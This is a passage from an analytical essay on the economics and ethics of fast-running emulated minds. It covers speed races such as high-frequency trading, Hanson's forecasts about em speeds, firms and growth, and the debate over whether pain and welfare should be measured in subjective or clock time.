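Together they then spend (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prize. If ten rivals compete for $1 million, each spends $90,000 and expects to win $100,000, for a profit of only $10,000. If they all agreed to spend half as much, their chances would stay the same and each would expect a profit of $55,000. But a rival who alone went back to spending $90,000 would expect a profit of about $92,000, so the agreement would be hard to keep.

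The same model gives a rough idea of how fast ems would run in such a contest. Suppose they pay $2 per subjective hour, and an em's chance of winning depends on how much it thinks before the contest ends. Each of the ten ems then buys 45,000 subjective hours. The speed it needs depends on how much clock time it has.

| Length of the contest | Speed factor each em would choose |
|---|---|
| One year | 5 |
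| One month | 62 |
| One hour | 45,000 |
| One second | 162 million |

The last figure is far above Hanson's estimate of the top cheap speed, so in a one-second contest the ems would run close to the limit of their hardware. In a year-long contest for the same prize, they would run only five times faster than humans. If a subjective hour cost $2,000 instead, all these speeds would be a thousand times lower. So even for a large prize, the ems would all run at top speed only if the contest were also short.

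The model assumes that a slightly faster rival is only slightly more likely to win, which limits the pressure to race. If the fastest competitor always won, even by a tiny margin, anyone below the maximum speed could lose to a rival who bought a little more. Competitors would keep buying speed until the hardware reached its limit or further speed cost more than the prize was worth.

### The speed race in financial markets

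Financial markets have already had a race of this kind. Most exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. If the price of a contract based on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast trading firms race to buy at the old prices before the sellers can cancel their offers. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) argues that this happens even when everyone sees the news at the same instant, because the exchange still has to process one order before the others.

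*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed among trading firms as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to invest in speed so that others can't trade against its outdated prices, and all of them end up paying. Ordinary investors bear the cost through a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) provides the best measurement of the race. Ordinary market data show only successful orders, so they don't identify who lost a race. The paper draws on 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. For each of the 100 largest companies' shares, there was about one race per minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and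 races made up about 22% of the trading volume in those shares.

An average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that firms race for about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion under different assumptions. They calculate that ending these races would reduce what investors pay to trade by 17%. The $5 billion is the prize, and firms keep secret how much they spend trying to win it. Six firms won 82% of the races. If they were identical and behaved as in Capponi and Zhu's model, they would spend five-sixths of the prize, but real firms differ in size and skill.

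Speed did bring benefits at first. Computerised trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, but most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, according to Aquilina and colleagues. Since then, firms have gone from competing over thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. This fits Sandberg's prediction that competitors will go past the efficient speed.

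He also warns that when the fastest competitor takes everything, speed matters more than accuracy. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Traders who stopped to check whether a new war had started would have been too late to profit.

Trading firms now compete over how soon they can start sending a message. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that on the derivatives exchange Eurex, the first few bytes of a message reserve its place in the queue at a network switch. This gave traders a reason to send messages only to hold a place. In 2020 Eurex gave them a separate address for orders they had begun by mistake, so that the switch could discard those orders.

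The trading firm Mosaic Finance later alleged that some competitors were streaming malformed pieces of messages that the exchange's monitoring didn't count. According to Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested that this gained a firm up to 6.4 nanoseconds and made it four times as likely to be first. Light travels less than two metres in that time. Eurex maintained that the practice was within its rules.

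Yet most trading firms never joined the race to trade faster. According to a news report that Henson quotes in his 2012 essay, high-frequency firms were about 2% of the 20,000 trading firms in the United States, although they accounted for nearly three-quarters of trades. A pension fund that plans to hold shares for 20 years gains little from buying them a millionth of a second sooner.

### When a race starts, and when it stops

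The trading race depends on rivals seeing the same opportunity at about the same time, when only one of them can take it and a tiny lead is enough to win. The opportunity must also be worth more than the cost of getting ahead, at least for the firms that take part. Two ems racing for the same patent might meet these conditions, but a thousand ems reading separate insurance claims don't, because one em's speed takes nothing from the others.

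Signal delay can end a race for speed. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks traders who buy a cryptocurrency and quickly resell it at a profit. On the exchange Binance, most of this trading once took 70 to 80 milliseconds between purchase and resale. As profits per trade fell, almost all of it moved below 10 milliseconds. A message takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between Binance and a server in Tokyo, so traders barely have time to learn that their purchase succeeded before they resell. Unless they can resell without waiting for confirmation, or get closer to the exchange, faster computers will gain them very little.

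Whoever runs the contest can also change its rules. Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a period such as a tenth of a second, then settle them all together at one price. A firm with a lead of 5 millionths of a second would then benefit only if news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second of the period, or about one time in 20,000. The rest of the time, it would have to offer a better price. Exchanges can also limit the methods firms use to race. Eurex (2025) told its members in a circular that from 20 April 2026 its caps on message traffic would also cover unusual signal patterns. Traders told Global Trading that this would end the technique Mosaic had complained about, but Eurex denied that the change was a ban.

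An organiser could also sell the advantage. On Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, delays are partly random, so traders used to race by sending many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum began auctioning a 200-millisecond head start, which the winner keeps for one minute. Capponi and Zhu found that duplicate transactions then fell relative to those on four other networks, while Arbitrum's revenue rose. Within Arbitrum alone, their estimates imply a drop of 36% to 44%, so much of the racing continued. These results cover only two months after the change.

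Ems would probably leave the fastest financial races to machines, much as human traders do now. A human takes about 0.2 seconds to react to a signal, so an em would have to run about 40,000 times faster than a human to react within 5 millionths of a second, and about 31 million times faster to react within 6.4 nanoseconds. Hanson's hardware estimate allows the first speed but not the second. In either case, a simple circuit could react sooner and at far lower cost.

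Minds would have more reason to race when a contest is short but requires thought, such as a negotiation with a deadline or an attack on a computer network. Even then, speed is worth little if it comes with worse judgement. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested language models as traders on historical prices, in a simulation where each opportunity lost value the longer a model took to respond. Smaller models answered sooner, but they often misread complicated patterns, and their bad decisions cancelled out the advantage. An em faces a different trade-off, because running faster doesn't make its thinking worse, but an employer choosing between a quick, simple program and a slower em would still have to weigh speed against judgement.

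An em also doesn't have to keep running at racing speed. If it races at *s* = 45,000 for one clock hour a month and otherwise runs at human speed, its average speed factor is only about 63.

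## What speeds employers would pay for

Most jobs don't depend on being a millionth of a second faster than a competitor. For ordinary work, an employer can buy a thousand subjective hours from one kilo-em or from a thousand human-speed ems for about the same price, so the choice between a few fast workers and many slow ones depends on which would do the job better.

### One fast mind in place of several

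Hanson argues that employers would hire fast ems mainly to make coordination easier. When two tasks affect each other, an employer can give them to two ems who talk now and then, or to one em who runs twice as fast and does both. The fast em doesn't have to explain either task to a coworker, but it loses time switching between tasks and is probably less skilled at each than a specialist would be.

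Keeping related tasks together can help in office work today. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, Trammell and Ho discuss an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who has to email someone and then talk to him about the same subject on a call. A language model might write the email faster, but she would then have to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself is quicker overall.

Suppose four ems at human speed each do one part of a project, and each spends 10% of its time keeping in touch with each of the other three. That leaves 70% for the work itself, so together they do 2.8 hours of work per clock hour. One em at *s* = 4 costs about the same as the four. If it loses 15% of its time to switching between parts and lack of practice, it does 3.4 hours of work per clock hour. But if the parts are nearly independent, and keeping in touch takes only 2% of each em's time per colleague,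 the four slow ems do 3.76 hours and are the better choice.

A fast em also uses up its career sooner in clock time. An em that looks after one machine for a subjective century at human speed will know that machine extremely well. At *s* = 100, it could look after 100 machines for one clock year and notice how a fault in one affects the others, but it would get only one subjective year of practice with each.

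Hanson thinks the case for speed is strongest in design and management. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012) describes a firm of 341 employees in which each boss supervises four people. The firm has 256 workers, 64 line managers, and three layers of senior managers, 21 in all, who spend much of their time in meetings. Hanson replaces those 21 with one em running 21 times as fast as everyone else. Line managers speed up when they meet this chief, so a meeting that feels an hour long to them takes them away from their teams for less than three minutes.

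The new chief has about 20 subjective minutes for each hour that a line manager works. Management still uses a quarter of the firm's computing, but one mind now knows everything the 21 used to tell one another. Hanson expects this would let firms grow larger before they became unmanageable.

Leaders would also benefit from running fast when they negotiate. In an hour of bargaining against someone at human speed, an em at *s* = 8 has eight hours to think. Hanson also expects the faster side to be harder to read. Most of the faster side's gain is taken from the other side, and it disappears if both pay for the same speed.

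Some projects have to finish quickly because the economy is changing around them. Suppose the economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects, and a product takes two subjective years to design. At human speed, the economy would double 24 times before the design was ready, growing nearly 17 million-fold. A kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster than a human, would finish the design in under 18 hours.

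### Why not speed up the whole firm?

When Hanson presented the 341-person firm, a critic on an online forum asked why only the chief should be fast. Sixteen workers, four line managers and a chief, all at *s* = 16, would do the same amount of front-line work.

| | Hanson's firm | The critic's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 256 at *s* = 1 | 16 at *s* = 16 |
| Line managers | 64 at *s* = 1 | 4 at *s* = 16 |
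| Chief | 1 at *s* = 21 | 1 at *s* = 16 |
| Computing, in units of one em at human speed | 341 | 336 |
| Minds to keep in memory | 321 | 21 |
| Chief's time per hour of a line manager's work | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

The critic thought the extra memory would make Hanson's firm too expensive. The highest of the earlier estimates based on hard-disk prices puts the cost of keeping a mind in memory at 1/40 of the cost of running it at human speed. At that ratio, the critic's firm would be less than 4% cheaper overall. With the middle estimate that Grace reported, a ten-billionth, the saving would be too small to notice. So the choice between the two firms depends on which would work better.

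One defender of Hanson argued that 16 fast workers would coordinate worse than 256 slow ones. That seems backwards, because the firm with 256 workers has 321 people and 51,360 possible pairs, while the firm with 16 has 21 people and only 210 pairs. The chief in Hanson's firm doesn't supervise the workers directly, and Hanson's reason for merging the senior managers applies equally well to workers whose tasks are related.

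Hanson replied that fast ems have to be close together to talk naturally, and that central sites are expensive. This hardly matters at the speeds in the example, because two ems at *s* = 16 could be 940 kilometres apart with a delay of only 0.1 subjective seconds. It matters more if every speed is 1,000 times higher, because with the same delay Hanson's workers could talk to clients up to 15 kilometres away, while the critic's could reach only 940 metres. The critic answered that there would still be plenty of people within that range, and that a fast em could slow down for an occasional distant call. Hanson responded that a task usually requires particular people. He is right about a worker who talks to distant clients all day, but a programmer who calls them once a week could easily slow down for the call.

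He also said that most tasks have to be done at a particular time and that finishing much sooner earns little. But the critic's firm uses speed to do the same work per clock hour with fewer people, not to finish sooner. Set times would be a problem only if many tasks came due at once. If 16 customers called at the same moment, one em at *s* = 16 could serve them all only by jumping between 16 conversations, which few people could do well.

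Another participant offered a better defence, imagining a firm that translates a book into 256 languages with workers who each know only one. The critic's 16 workers would each need to know 16 languages. Hanson assumes that nobody can copy a skill from one em's brain into another's, so a firm that needs many different specialists has to employ many ems.

The same participant suggested that the workers might already be running at the top cheap speed, so only the chief would pay the premium for going faster. With the cost formula used earlier, workers at *s* = 1,000,000 pay a premium of 1% and a chief at 21 million pays 21%. Running everyone at 16 million would add 16% to the cost of every subjective hour, which would make the critic's firm about 12% more expensive than Hanson's. The suggestion would help Hanson if the top cheap speed were only a few thousand, as it would be under the less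 optimistic hardware estimates, but not if typical workers run at 1,000 and the top cheap speed is a million.

The critic is therefore right that, at least well below the top cheap speed, cost alone gives a firm no reason to run its workers slower than its chief. A firm whose workers do similar, closely connected tasks would do better with a few fast workers. Many slower workers make sense where the work needs many different skills or constant contact with people far away.

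Another critic doubted that ems would need firms at all, because an employer could copy an em for each task, collect the result and delete the copy, much as a computer program calls a function. Someone else in the discussion replied with the example of 50 researchers improving how industrial robots recognise objects. Each result affects which experiments are worth doing next, so someone has to keep moving the researchers between topics, and they have to explain their findings to one another.

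### Fast rest and standard speeds

Employers might also pay to run ems faster while they rest. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. A kilo-em would work those 12 hours in 43 seconds of clock time, then rest for another 43 at the same speed. If it rested at *s* = 8,000, its break would last only 5.4 seconds, and it would be working 89% of the time instead of half.

Changing speed that often could be difficult. Even over the fast link described earlier, moving a mind to other hardware takes 100 seconds, and a kilo-em's day lasts only 86 seconds, so the em would need hardware that could change speed without a move. On the reversible computers described earlier, running at eight times the normal frequency makes each subjective hour about four times as expensive. Resting at that speed would more than double the em's total running cost. Two ems working in shifts would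 cover the whole job at the normal price per hour, so fast rest would be worth paying for only when the job was very hard to hand over.

Ems who talk to one another often have a reason to run at the same speed. Hanson therefore expects speeds to cluster around a few standards, each about eight times faster than the one below. Eight such standards would cover the range from human speed to about two million times that. An em whose ideal speed fell between two standards would run at most about 2.8 times too fast or too slow, but it would have many more people to talk to.

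Ems who deal mainly with humans would stay near human speed, and slower ems could speed up temporarily to meet with faster ones. Hanson expects fast ems to have higher status, partly because they would tend to be richer, hold senior jobs and win arguments, so the speed standards would also become social classes. These classes might live in different districts. City centres would attract faster ems, but Hanson expects the very fastest to live mostly on the outskirts, presumably because they would rarely deal with anyone outside their own small group.

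### How Hanson arrives at a thousand

In *Variations*, another part of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the first ems to run near human speed and most ems to move soon afterward to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or 250 to 4,000 times. One argument supports running at least that fast, and another supports not running much faster.

The first concerns careers. An em's training goes out of date as the economy changes, and Hanson uses the time the economy takes to double as a measure of how quickly this happens. He expects ems to run fast enough to fit a whole career into one doubling. In a question-and-answer article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he put a useful career at perhaps a subjective century. The necessary speed is then

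*s* = length of career ÷ doubling time

With a doubling time of one month, this comes to 1,200. At exactly 1,000, a subjective century takes about five weeks.

The second argument is that kilo-ems are slow enough to deal with people across much of a large city without moving their brains, while signal delay would stop much faster ems from doing so.

| Speed factor | Clock time for a subjective century | Greatest distance for a 0.1-second delay |
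|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21 weeks | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 15 km |
| 4,000 | 9 days | 3.7 km |

At 250 times human speed, an em would see the economy double nearly five times during its career. An em running at 4,000 times human speed would retire long before its skills were out of date, but in a flat, evenly populated city, it could meet only a sixteenth as many people as one running at 1,000 times human speed.

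Hanson expects the typical speed to fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them, but it might fall quickly. If a flat city grew only outwards, two doublings of its area would double its radius, and ems would have to halve their speed to stay in touch with the same share of the population. If the area doubled every month, they would have to halve their speed every two months. The decline would be slow only if most of the growth went into taller buildings and denser hardware.

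Copying weakens the career argument. Suppose a job takes five subjective years to learn. An em at *s* = 1,000 learns it in less than two days. For the rest of the month, its employer could keep it at that speed or run 1,000 copies of it at human speed. Either way, the employer gets about 78 subjective years of trained work.

The difference appears when the job changes. If a new tool takes ten hours to learn, the kilo-em spends ten hours on it, but the copies spend 10,000 hours between them. The employer could replace them all with copies of one that had learned the tool, but would lose what the others knew about their own clients. In a reply to a reader of the economics website Econlib, Hanson pointed out that many workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

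But he also expects that copies lasting no more than a working day will do most of the work. These copies have no careers to protect, so the argument applies directly only to the longer-lived ems they are copied from. The copies might still run at the same speed as those ems so that they can talk to everyone else more easily.

### What if the economy grows more slowly?

The figure of 1,000 also depends on Hanson's forecast of growth.

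| Time for the economy to double | Speed that fits a century-long career into it |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 5,200 |
| 1 month | 1,200 |
| 1 year | 100 |
| 7.5 years | 13 |
| 15 years, roughly the recent rate | 7 |

Hanson has two reasons for assuming the economy would double every month. One is that a 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The other reason is the history of growth. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster again. Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

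The economist Bryan Caplan rejects this forecast. On Econlib in 2016, he predicted that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because of too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. In his longer Econlib review, he mentioned zoning laws, natural resources, and any essential task that ems did badly and humans had to do at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. In a later Econlib post, he interpreted "much faster" growth as a few extra percentage points a year.

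Caplan is right that the printer is weak evidence. An em economy would also have to copy chip factories, which now take years to build. If everything else could double in a month but those factories took three years, the supply of chips would soon limit growth in the number of ems. A doubling time of three years would reduce the speed needed for a century-long career to 33 times human speed.

Slower growth removes the pressure to run at 1,000 times human speed, but it doesn't give ems a reason to run at 33 times. A subjective hour costs about the same at either speed, and the faster em can coordinate more tasks. An em that needs to meet people across a city still has a reason not to go much beyond 1,000, because of signal delay. So if Caplan is right about growth, working speeds would probably vary more, with jobs that need many specialists near the bottom of the range and jobs that need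 close coordination near the top.

### Whether faster minds make the economy grow faster

Hanson doesn't think running ems faster would increase growth much. He expects an em economy to grow quickly because its factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Today, people can build machines much faster than they can raise and train someone to operate them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Ems would remove that limit whatever speed they ran at. A factory that makes enough hardware for 1,000 subjective hours of work per clock hour adds the same amount of labour whether its customers run one em at a thousand times human speed or a thousand ems at human speed.

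Research might be an exception, because each discovery builds on earlier ones. Some people have argued that fast researchers would make the age of ems very short. They imagine a million ems working on other kinds of AI, each a hundred times as productive as an average researcher and running at a million times human speed. If the field previously had a thousand average researchers and needed another three centuries of their work, the ems would have a hundred billion times their capacity and would finish in a tenth of a second.

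Hanson first objects that this would take as much hardware as a trillion ems running at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could try it. That is true of doing it in a tenth of a second, but a slower version would be cheap. Three centuries of work by a thousand people is 300,000 years of research, or 3,000 years for researchers a hundred times as productive. Three kilo-ems could do that in one clock year. At $2 per subjective hour, the lowest of the earlier estimates, it would cost about $53 million.

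He also doubts that anyone could find researchers a hundred times better than average. Some people publish far more than others, but copies of them assigned to new topics might not repeat that success. The project would still be possible with average researchers, but it would be more expensive, requiring 300 kilo-ems and costing $5.3 billion.

He also objects that fast ems would speed up every field that doesn't depend heavily on slow physical processes, so AI research would have no special lead over the rest of the economy. This is a good reply to the claim that AI would advance much faster than everything else, but it doesn't show that overall growth would stay the same.

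Finally, he argues that extra research brings diminishing returns. In some fields, progress seems to rise with only the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many people make ten times as much progress. But those people work at the same time, often on the same ideas. One researcher at *s* = 100 can build each idea on the last, so there is less reason to expect progress to rise with only the square root of speed.

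Hanson's stronger point is that most innovation comes from practice, not formal research. If half the time needed to develop a technology goes into trying it out in ordinary use, and nobody can shorten that half, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the speed of development. In an em economy, though, many users would also be fast, so they could try out new software at their own speed, but not new crops. The estimate of three centuries also looks wrong now, because AI has advanced much faster than he expected.

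Economists who study AI now face a similar question about research. Phil Trammell of Stanford told Anson Ho of Epoch AI that a widely used growth model, named after the economist Chad Jones, puts no firm limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers, progress becomes infinitely fast. Trammell thinks this can't be right, because however many engineers a company sends to improve an assembly line, they can achieve only so much in five minutes.

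He blames this partly on slow communication between human brains. People struggle to divide a large project when each only vaguely understands how their part fits in. Trammell suggests that AI could relieve the problem by replacing several employees with one larger mind. A faster mind could also reduce the need for communication, as it does for Hanson's chief, who no longer needs meetings with 20 other managers. If slow communication is a major obstacle to research, speed could raise growth more than Hanson allows, at least in work that doesn't have to wait for experiments.

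Faster innovation could also discourage investment. In another kind of growth model that Trammell describes, companies pay for research because a patent or trade secret protects them from competitors for a while. If rivals can replace each new product almost at once, its inventor may never recover the cost of the research. Trammell sees signs of this among companies that sell language models, whose customers quickly switch to whichever company has the best one.

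A company can also profit from speed without adding much to the economy. Trammell gives the example of an online shop that earns billions by narrowly beating a rival that would have served customers almost as well. If a firm pays for kilo-ems to launch a service one day before its competitor, it may win the whole market, but its customers gain only one extra day of use.

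## Whether a life is measured in subjective or clock time

Suppose a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, has a toothache for one hour by the clock. It lives through 1,000 subjective hours of pain, or about six weeks. This may be a thousand times as bad as an hour's toothache in a human, or no worse, depending on whether the badness of pain grows with subjective time or clock time.

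Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, give two cases where the choice between subjective and clock time matters. If a court sentences an emulation to four years in prison, it has to decide which kind of years to count. For a kilo-em, four clock years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would take a day and a half of clock time. And if a human and a fast AI are both in pain, it may be more urgent to help the AI, because it suffers more during each second of delay.

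### Running faster is different from feeling time drag

Humans sometimes feel that time has slowed down. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Andreas Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour. The car stopped within a few seconds, but to the student it seemed to take five minutes.

One explanation is that the student's thoughts sped up while the road did not, and the mismatch made the road seem slow. When a computer speeds up a whole mind and its virtual surroundings together, there is no mismatch, so a kilo-em with a toothache feels the same pain it would feel at human speed. As Mogensen says, time would seem neither fast nor slow to a hummingbird or a fast emulation in its normal state.

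Someone who has been in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. Mogensen calls a belief about how long something lasted "judged duration" and separates it from "felt duration", the experience of time passing at a certain rate. Psychologists have found that the two often diverge. For sounds lasting up to half a minute, people's reports of how quickly time seemed to pass were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted.

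Subjective time, in the sense of processing done, differs from both clock time and how much time a person feels has passed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a stimulant drug that makes thoughts race. The user may feel that more time has passed, but the basic operations of the brain have probably not sped up much. The brain jumps from one thought to the next more often and spends less subjective time on each.

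### The case for subjective time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest using an experience's subjective length whenever its length matters in its own right. They call this the "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time" and state it without arguing for it.

Bostrom's *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* (2006) had already argued something similar about desires. He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who live for two hours each. Alice wants a wall to be yellow the whole time. Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Long after both are dead, a painter who cares only about their wishes has to choose one colour. Bostrom divides each life into one-minute moments and counts 120 that favour yellow, 60 blue and 60 green, so the painter should choose yellow.

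He counts these moments in subjective time. If Bob had been an emulation at *s* = 3, each of his two wishes would have lasted 180 subjective minutes, so blue and green would tie and both would beat yellow.

This principle may not apply to desires. One of Mogensen's readers imagined two people who both want to marry, have children and see less suffering in the world, but one lives twice as fast as the other. The reader thought the faster person's wishes should count about the same as the slower person's, because both people care about how the world turns out. The principle fits pain better, because pain is bad for how it feels while it lasts.

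The main argument about pain starts from a simulation. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later use the recording to simulate her whole life, several times, at different speeds. If she lived to 80, a run that finishes in an hour has a speed factor of about 700,000. The argument then has four steps:

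1. Every run contains the same experiences in the same order.
2. Experiences that are the same from the inside are equally good or bad for the person who has them.
3. So every run is equally good or bad for the person in it, as far as her experiences go.
4. The runs take very different amounts of clock time, so clock time can't be what determines how much an experience counts. Subjective time can, because it is the same in every run.

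If this is right, an hour of toothache at *s* = 1,000 is as bad as 1,000 hours of it at human speed.

The first step assumes that a computer can produce conscious experience, and that changing its speed doesn't change or remove that experience. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss a reason to doubt the second assumption. Standard theories of computation describe the order of a computer's steps but not how long they take. Some philosophers think timing can be part of the computation itself, so a run at the wrong speed might not be the same computation. But Simone's simulation keeps all its relative timings. If one neuron takes twice as long as another to fire after a signal, it does so at any speed. Someone who rejects the first step on these grounds has to explain why absolute timing matters too.

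The second step is a claim about value. Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) defends it by arguing that the value of an experience in itself depends only on what it is like to have it. This is the step Mogensen attacks.

### A mind that stops between steps

Another argument for subjective time concerns suspension, and doesn't depend on what people can tell from the inside. Bostrom points out that a computer can suspend an emulation while keeping its mental state in memory. If the suspended time added weight to the emulation's desires, it could make any wish as important as it liked by staying suspended long enough. Likewise, a human who wanted to be king could sleep dreamlessly for many thousands of years and wake with a claim that outweighed everyone else's objections.

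He then argues that a slow emulation is equivalent to a fast one that pauses after every cycle of its computer. If a brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a machine running it at *s* = 1,000 finishes each step in 0.1 microseconds. If the machine then waits 99.9 microseconds before starting the next step, the emulation runs at human speed. If nobody suffers during the waits, an hour of toothache without them is as bad as 1,000 hours of toothache with them.

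A defender of clock time could argue that experience continues during the waits. Mogensen mentions the idea that human consciousness might work like a liquid crystal screen, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it. If a computer also held an experience this way during a wait, the pain would last the whole hour. But Campero and colleagues repeat Derek Shiller's question about a computation paused partway through an experience for 1,000 years. The screen theory implies that a mind paused in pain would suffer for the whole 1,000 years, although nothing in the machine was changing, and few people would accept that.

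The defender could instead agree that waits don't count, and measure only the clock time during which the machine is working. Then the badness of a toothache depends on how the engineers slowed the machine down. A reader of Mogensen's forum summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, noted that lowering an ordinary processor's frequency only lengthens the delay between rounds of signals, without slowing the signals themselves. On such a chip, an hour of toothache at human speed might contain only 3.6 seconds of actual pain. On a reversible chip, whose gates change gradually to save energy, the pain might fill the whole hour. The second toothache would then be a thousand times worse than the first, even though the two emulations would think and say exactly the same things.

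Someone who thinks of pain as a physical event, like a fire, might accept this, since how long a fire lasts depends on how its fuel burns. I expect most people would find it harder to believe than the claim that speed doesn't matter. The pause case is therefore the best evidence for the subjective view, although it is still an appeal to intuition.

### Mogensen's objection

Mogensen argues that nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that would make it matter for its own sake. He examines two theories.

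According to one of them, events feel longer when more conscious thought accompanies them, as in the student's car. He finds this a plausible account of the feeling but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are moving faster than the world outside. Racing thoughts could make a pain more intense, for example by adding dread, but then the pain would be worse because of its intensity, not because of the speed of the thoughts.

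On the other theory, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Some evidence suggests that human perception updates in frames. People watching a spinning disc in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. Mogensen considers two reasons why more frames might make a pain worse.

More frames could make a pain worse by capturing peaks that fewer frames would blur. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and the intensity alternates evenly between 10 and 0. The average badness is then 50, but if slower frames blurred the intensity into a steady 5, the badness would be 25. This gives no reason to think that more frames would make a steady pain worse.

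The second is that people might be briefly unconscious between frames, so that packing the frames more closely would fill more of each hour with pain. This could increase the pain only up to a limit. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by

1 + *y*/*x*

If consciousness came in frames of 10 milliseconds separated by unconscious gaps of 40, filling the gaps could make a pain at most five times as bad. For a thousandfold increase, people would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of their waking lives. Mogensen adds that this explanation supports clock time, since the pain is worse only because it takes up more clock time.

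These are good reasons to doubt that felt duration matters, but they apply less to clock speed. A kilo-em in a virtual world running at the same speed has no racing thoughts and notices no more detail per subjective second than before. Its frames and gaps shrink by the same factor. Someone who favours subjective time can agree with Mogensen about felt duration and still hold that the kilo-em has more pain in an hour of clock time, because it has more experience in that time.

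His reply to the Simone argument is that calling two experiences the same from the inside requires comparing them moment by moment, and so deciding which moments to pair. If the moments are paired by clock time, Simone's runs are very different, since after ten minutes the copy whose whole life takes an hour is about 13 years old, while a slow one has barely been born. Pairing them by subjective time makes the runs match, but it assumes that subjective time is the right measure, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

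A third option is to call two experiences the same if their moments can be paired so that the person could never tell the members of a pair apart. Mogensen tests this with a mind that has almost no memory and feels a perfectly steady pain, for one second in one case and two seconds in another. Pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one. The mind can't tell the moments in any pair apart, so the two pains are the same from the inside, yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one. Experiences can therefore be the same in this sense and differ in value, so step two of the Simone argument fails.

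One reader of the forum summary thought this kind of pairing was a poor test of sameness, because the numbers from 0 to 1 can be paired in the same way with the numbers from 0 to 2, a range twice as long. Mogensen answered that his test also requires that the person be unable to tell the paired moments apart.

For a digital mind, the defender can give a better reply by replacing "the same from the inside" with "the same computation, step for step". Mogensen's pairing works because a continuous second contains infinitely many moments. But a brain model with steps of 0.1 milliseconds takes 10,000 steps for one subjective second and 20,000 for two, and those steps can't be paired one-to-one. Simone's fast and slow runs have the same number of steps, so they still match.

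Mogensen rejects this version too. He agrees that a theory of computation doesn't specify how long each step takes, but he regards that as a gap in the theory. Conscious experience happens in time, so a description that leaves time out must be incomplete, and we can't conclude from the omission that time doesn't matter.

The reader who doubted that speed matters for desires replied that the argument doesn't need computers. It could instead use two identical living brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast and for half as long. The reader thought any plausible theory should give their experiences equal value. Mogensen answered that this version also relies on a description that leaves out time. He added that he had tried to show only that this was a bad argument against clock time mattering in such cases, not that clock time does matter.

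If Mogensen is right, the Simone argument doesn't establish that subjective time is the correct measure, but the pause case still counts in its favour. Mogensen doesn't fully endorse clock time. In an earlier version of the paper, he wrote that clock time was more plausible than it first appears, but that perhaps neither kind of duration matters fundamentally.

### Length as a number of states

Another reader, Vasco, suggested that an experience is a series of separate states and that its length is the number of states. If the states are steps of a computation, this supports measuring a life in subjective time, since the same program run takes the same number of steps at any speed.

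But the number of steps depends partly on the programmer. If someone simulated the same brain in steps of 0.05 milliseconds instead of 0.1, the emulation would take twice as many steps per subjective second, though its toothache would surely not become twice as bad. A better measure is how much of the original brain's activity the steps represent, and this article's speed factor uses that measure.

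Vasco instead thinks that time itself comes in tiny indivisible units, and that a mind is in one state during each unit, so a slower run passes through more states. In his example, a very simple mind goes through four states with values 0, 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. At half speed each state occurs twice, and the total is 4. On this view, slowing down a good life makes it better, as it would if clock time counted.

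Under his rule for speeding up, a run that is slowed to half speed and then returned to its original speed ends up with twice its original value. The rule adds neighbouring states together, so the original four states become two worth 1 each, and the total stays at 2. Applying it to the half-speed run gives 0, 2, 0 and 2, for a total of 4. Mogensen's own objection was that units of physical time need not correspond to units of experience, so the same computation could be spread over more or fewer of them.

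A third reader asked what would happen if moments of experience had no length and were separated by gaps. Their total clock time would be zero however many there were, so a life full of pain would contain no pain as measured by clock time. The natural remedy is to count the moments instead, and a fast run has as many as a slow one. Mogensen said he would have to think more about this objection.

### Whether an experience has a length of its own

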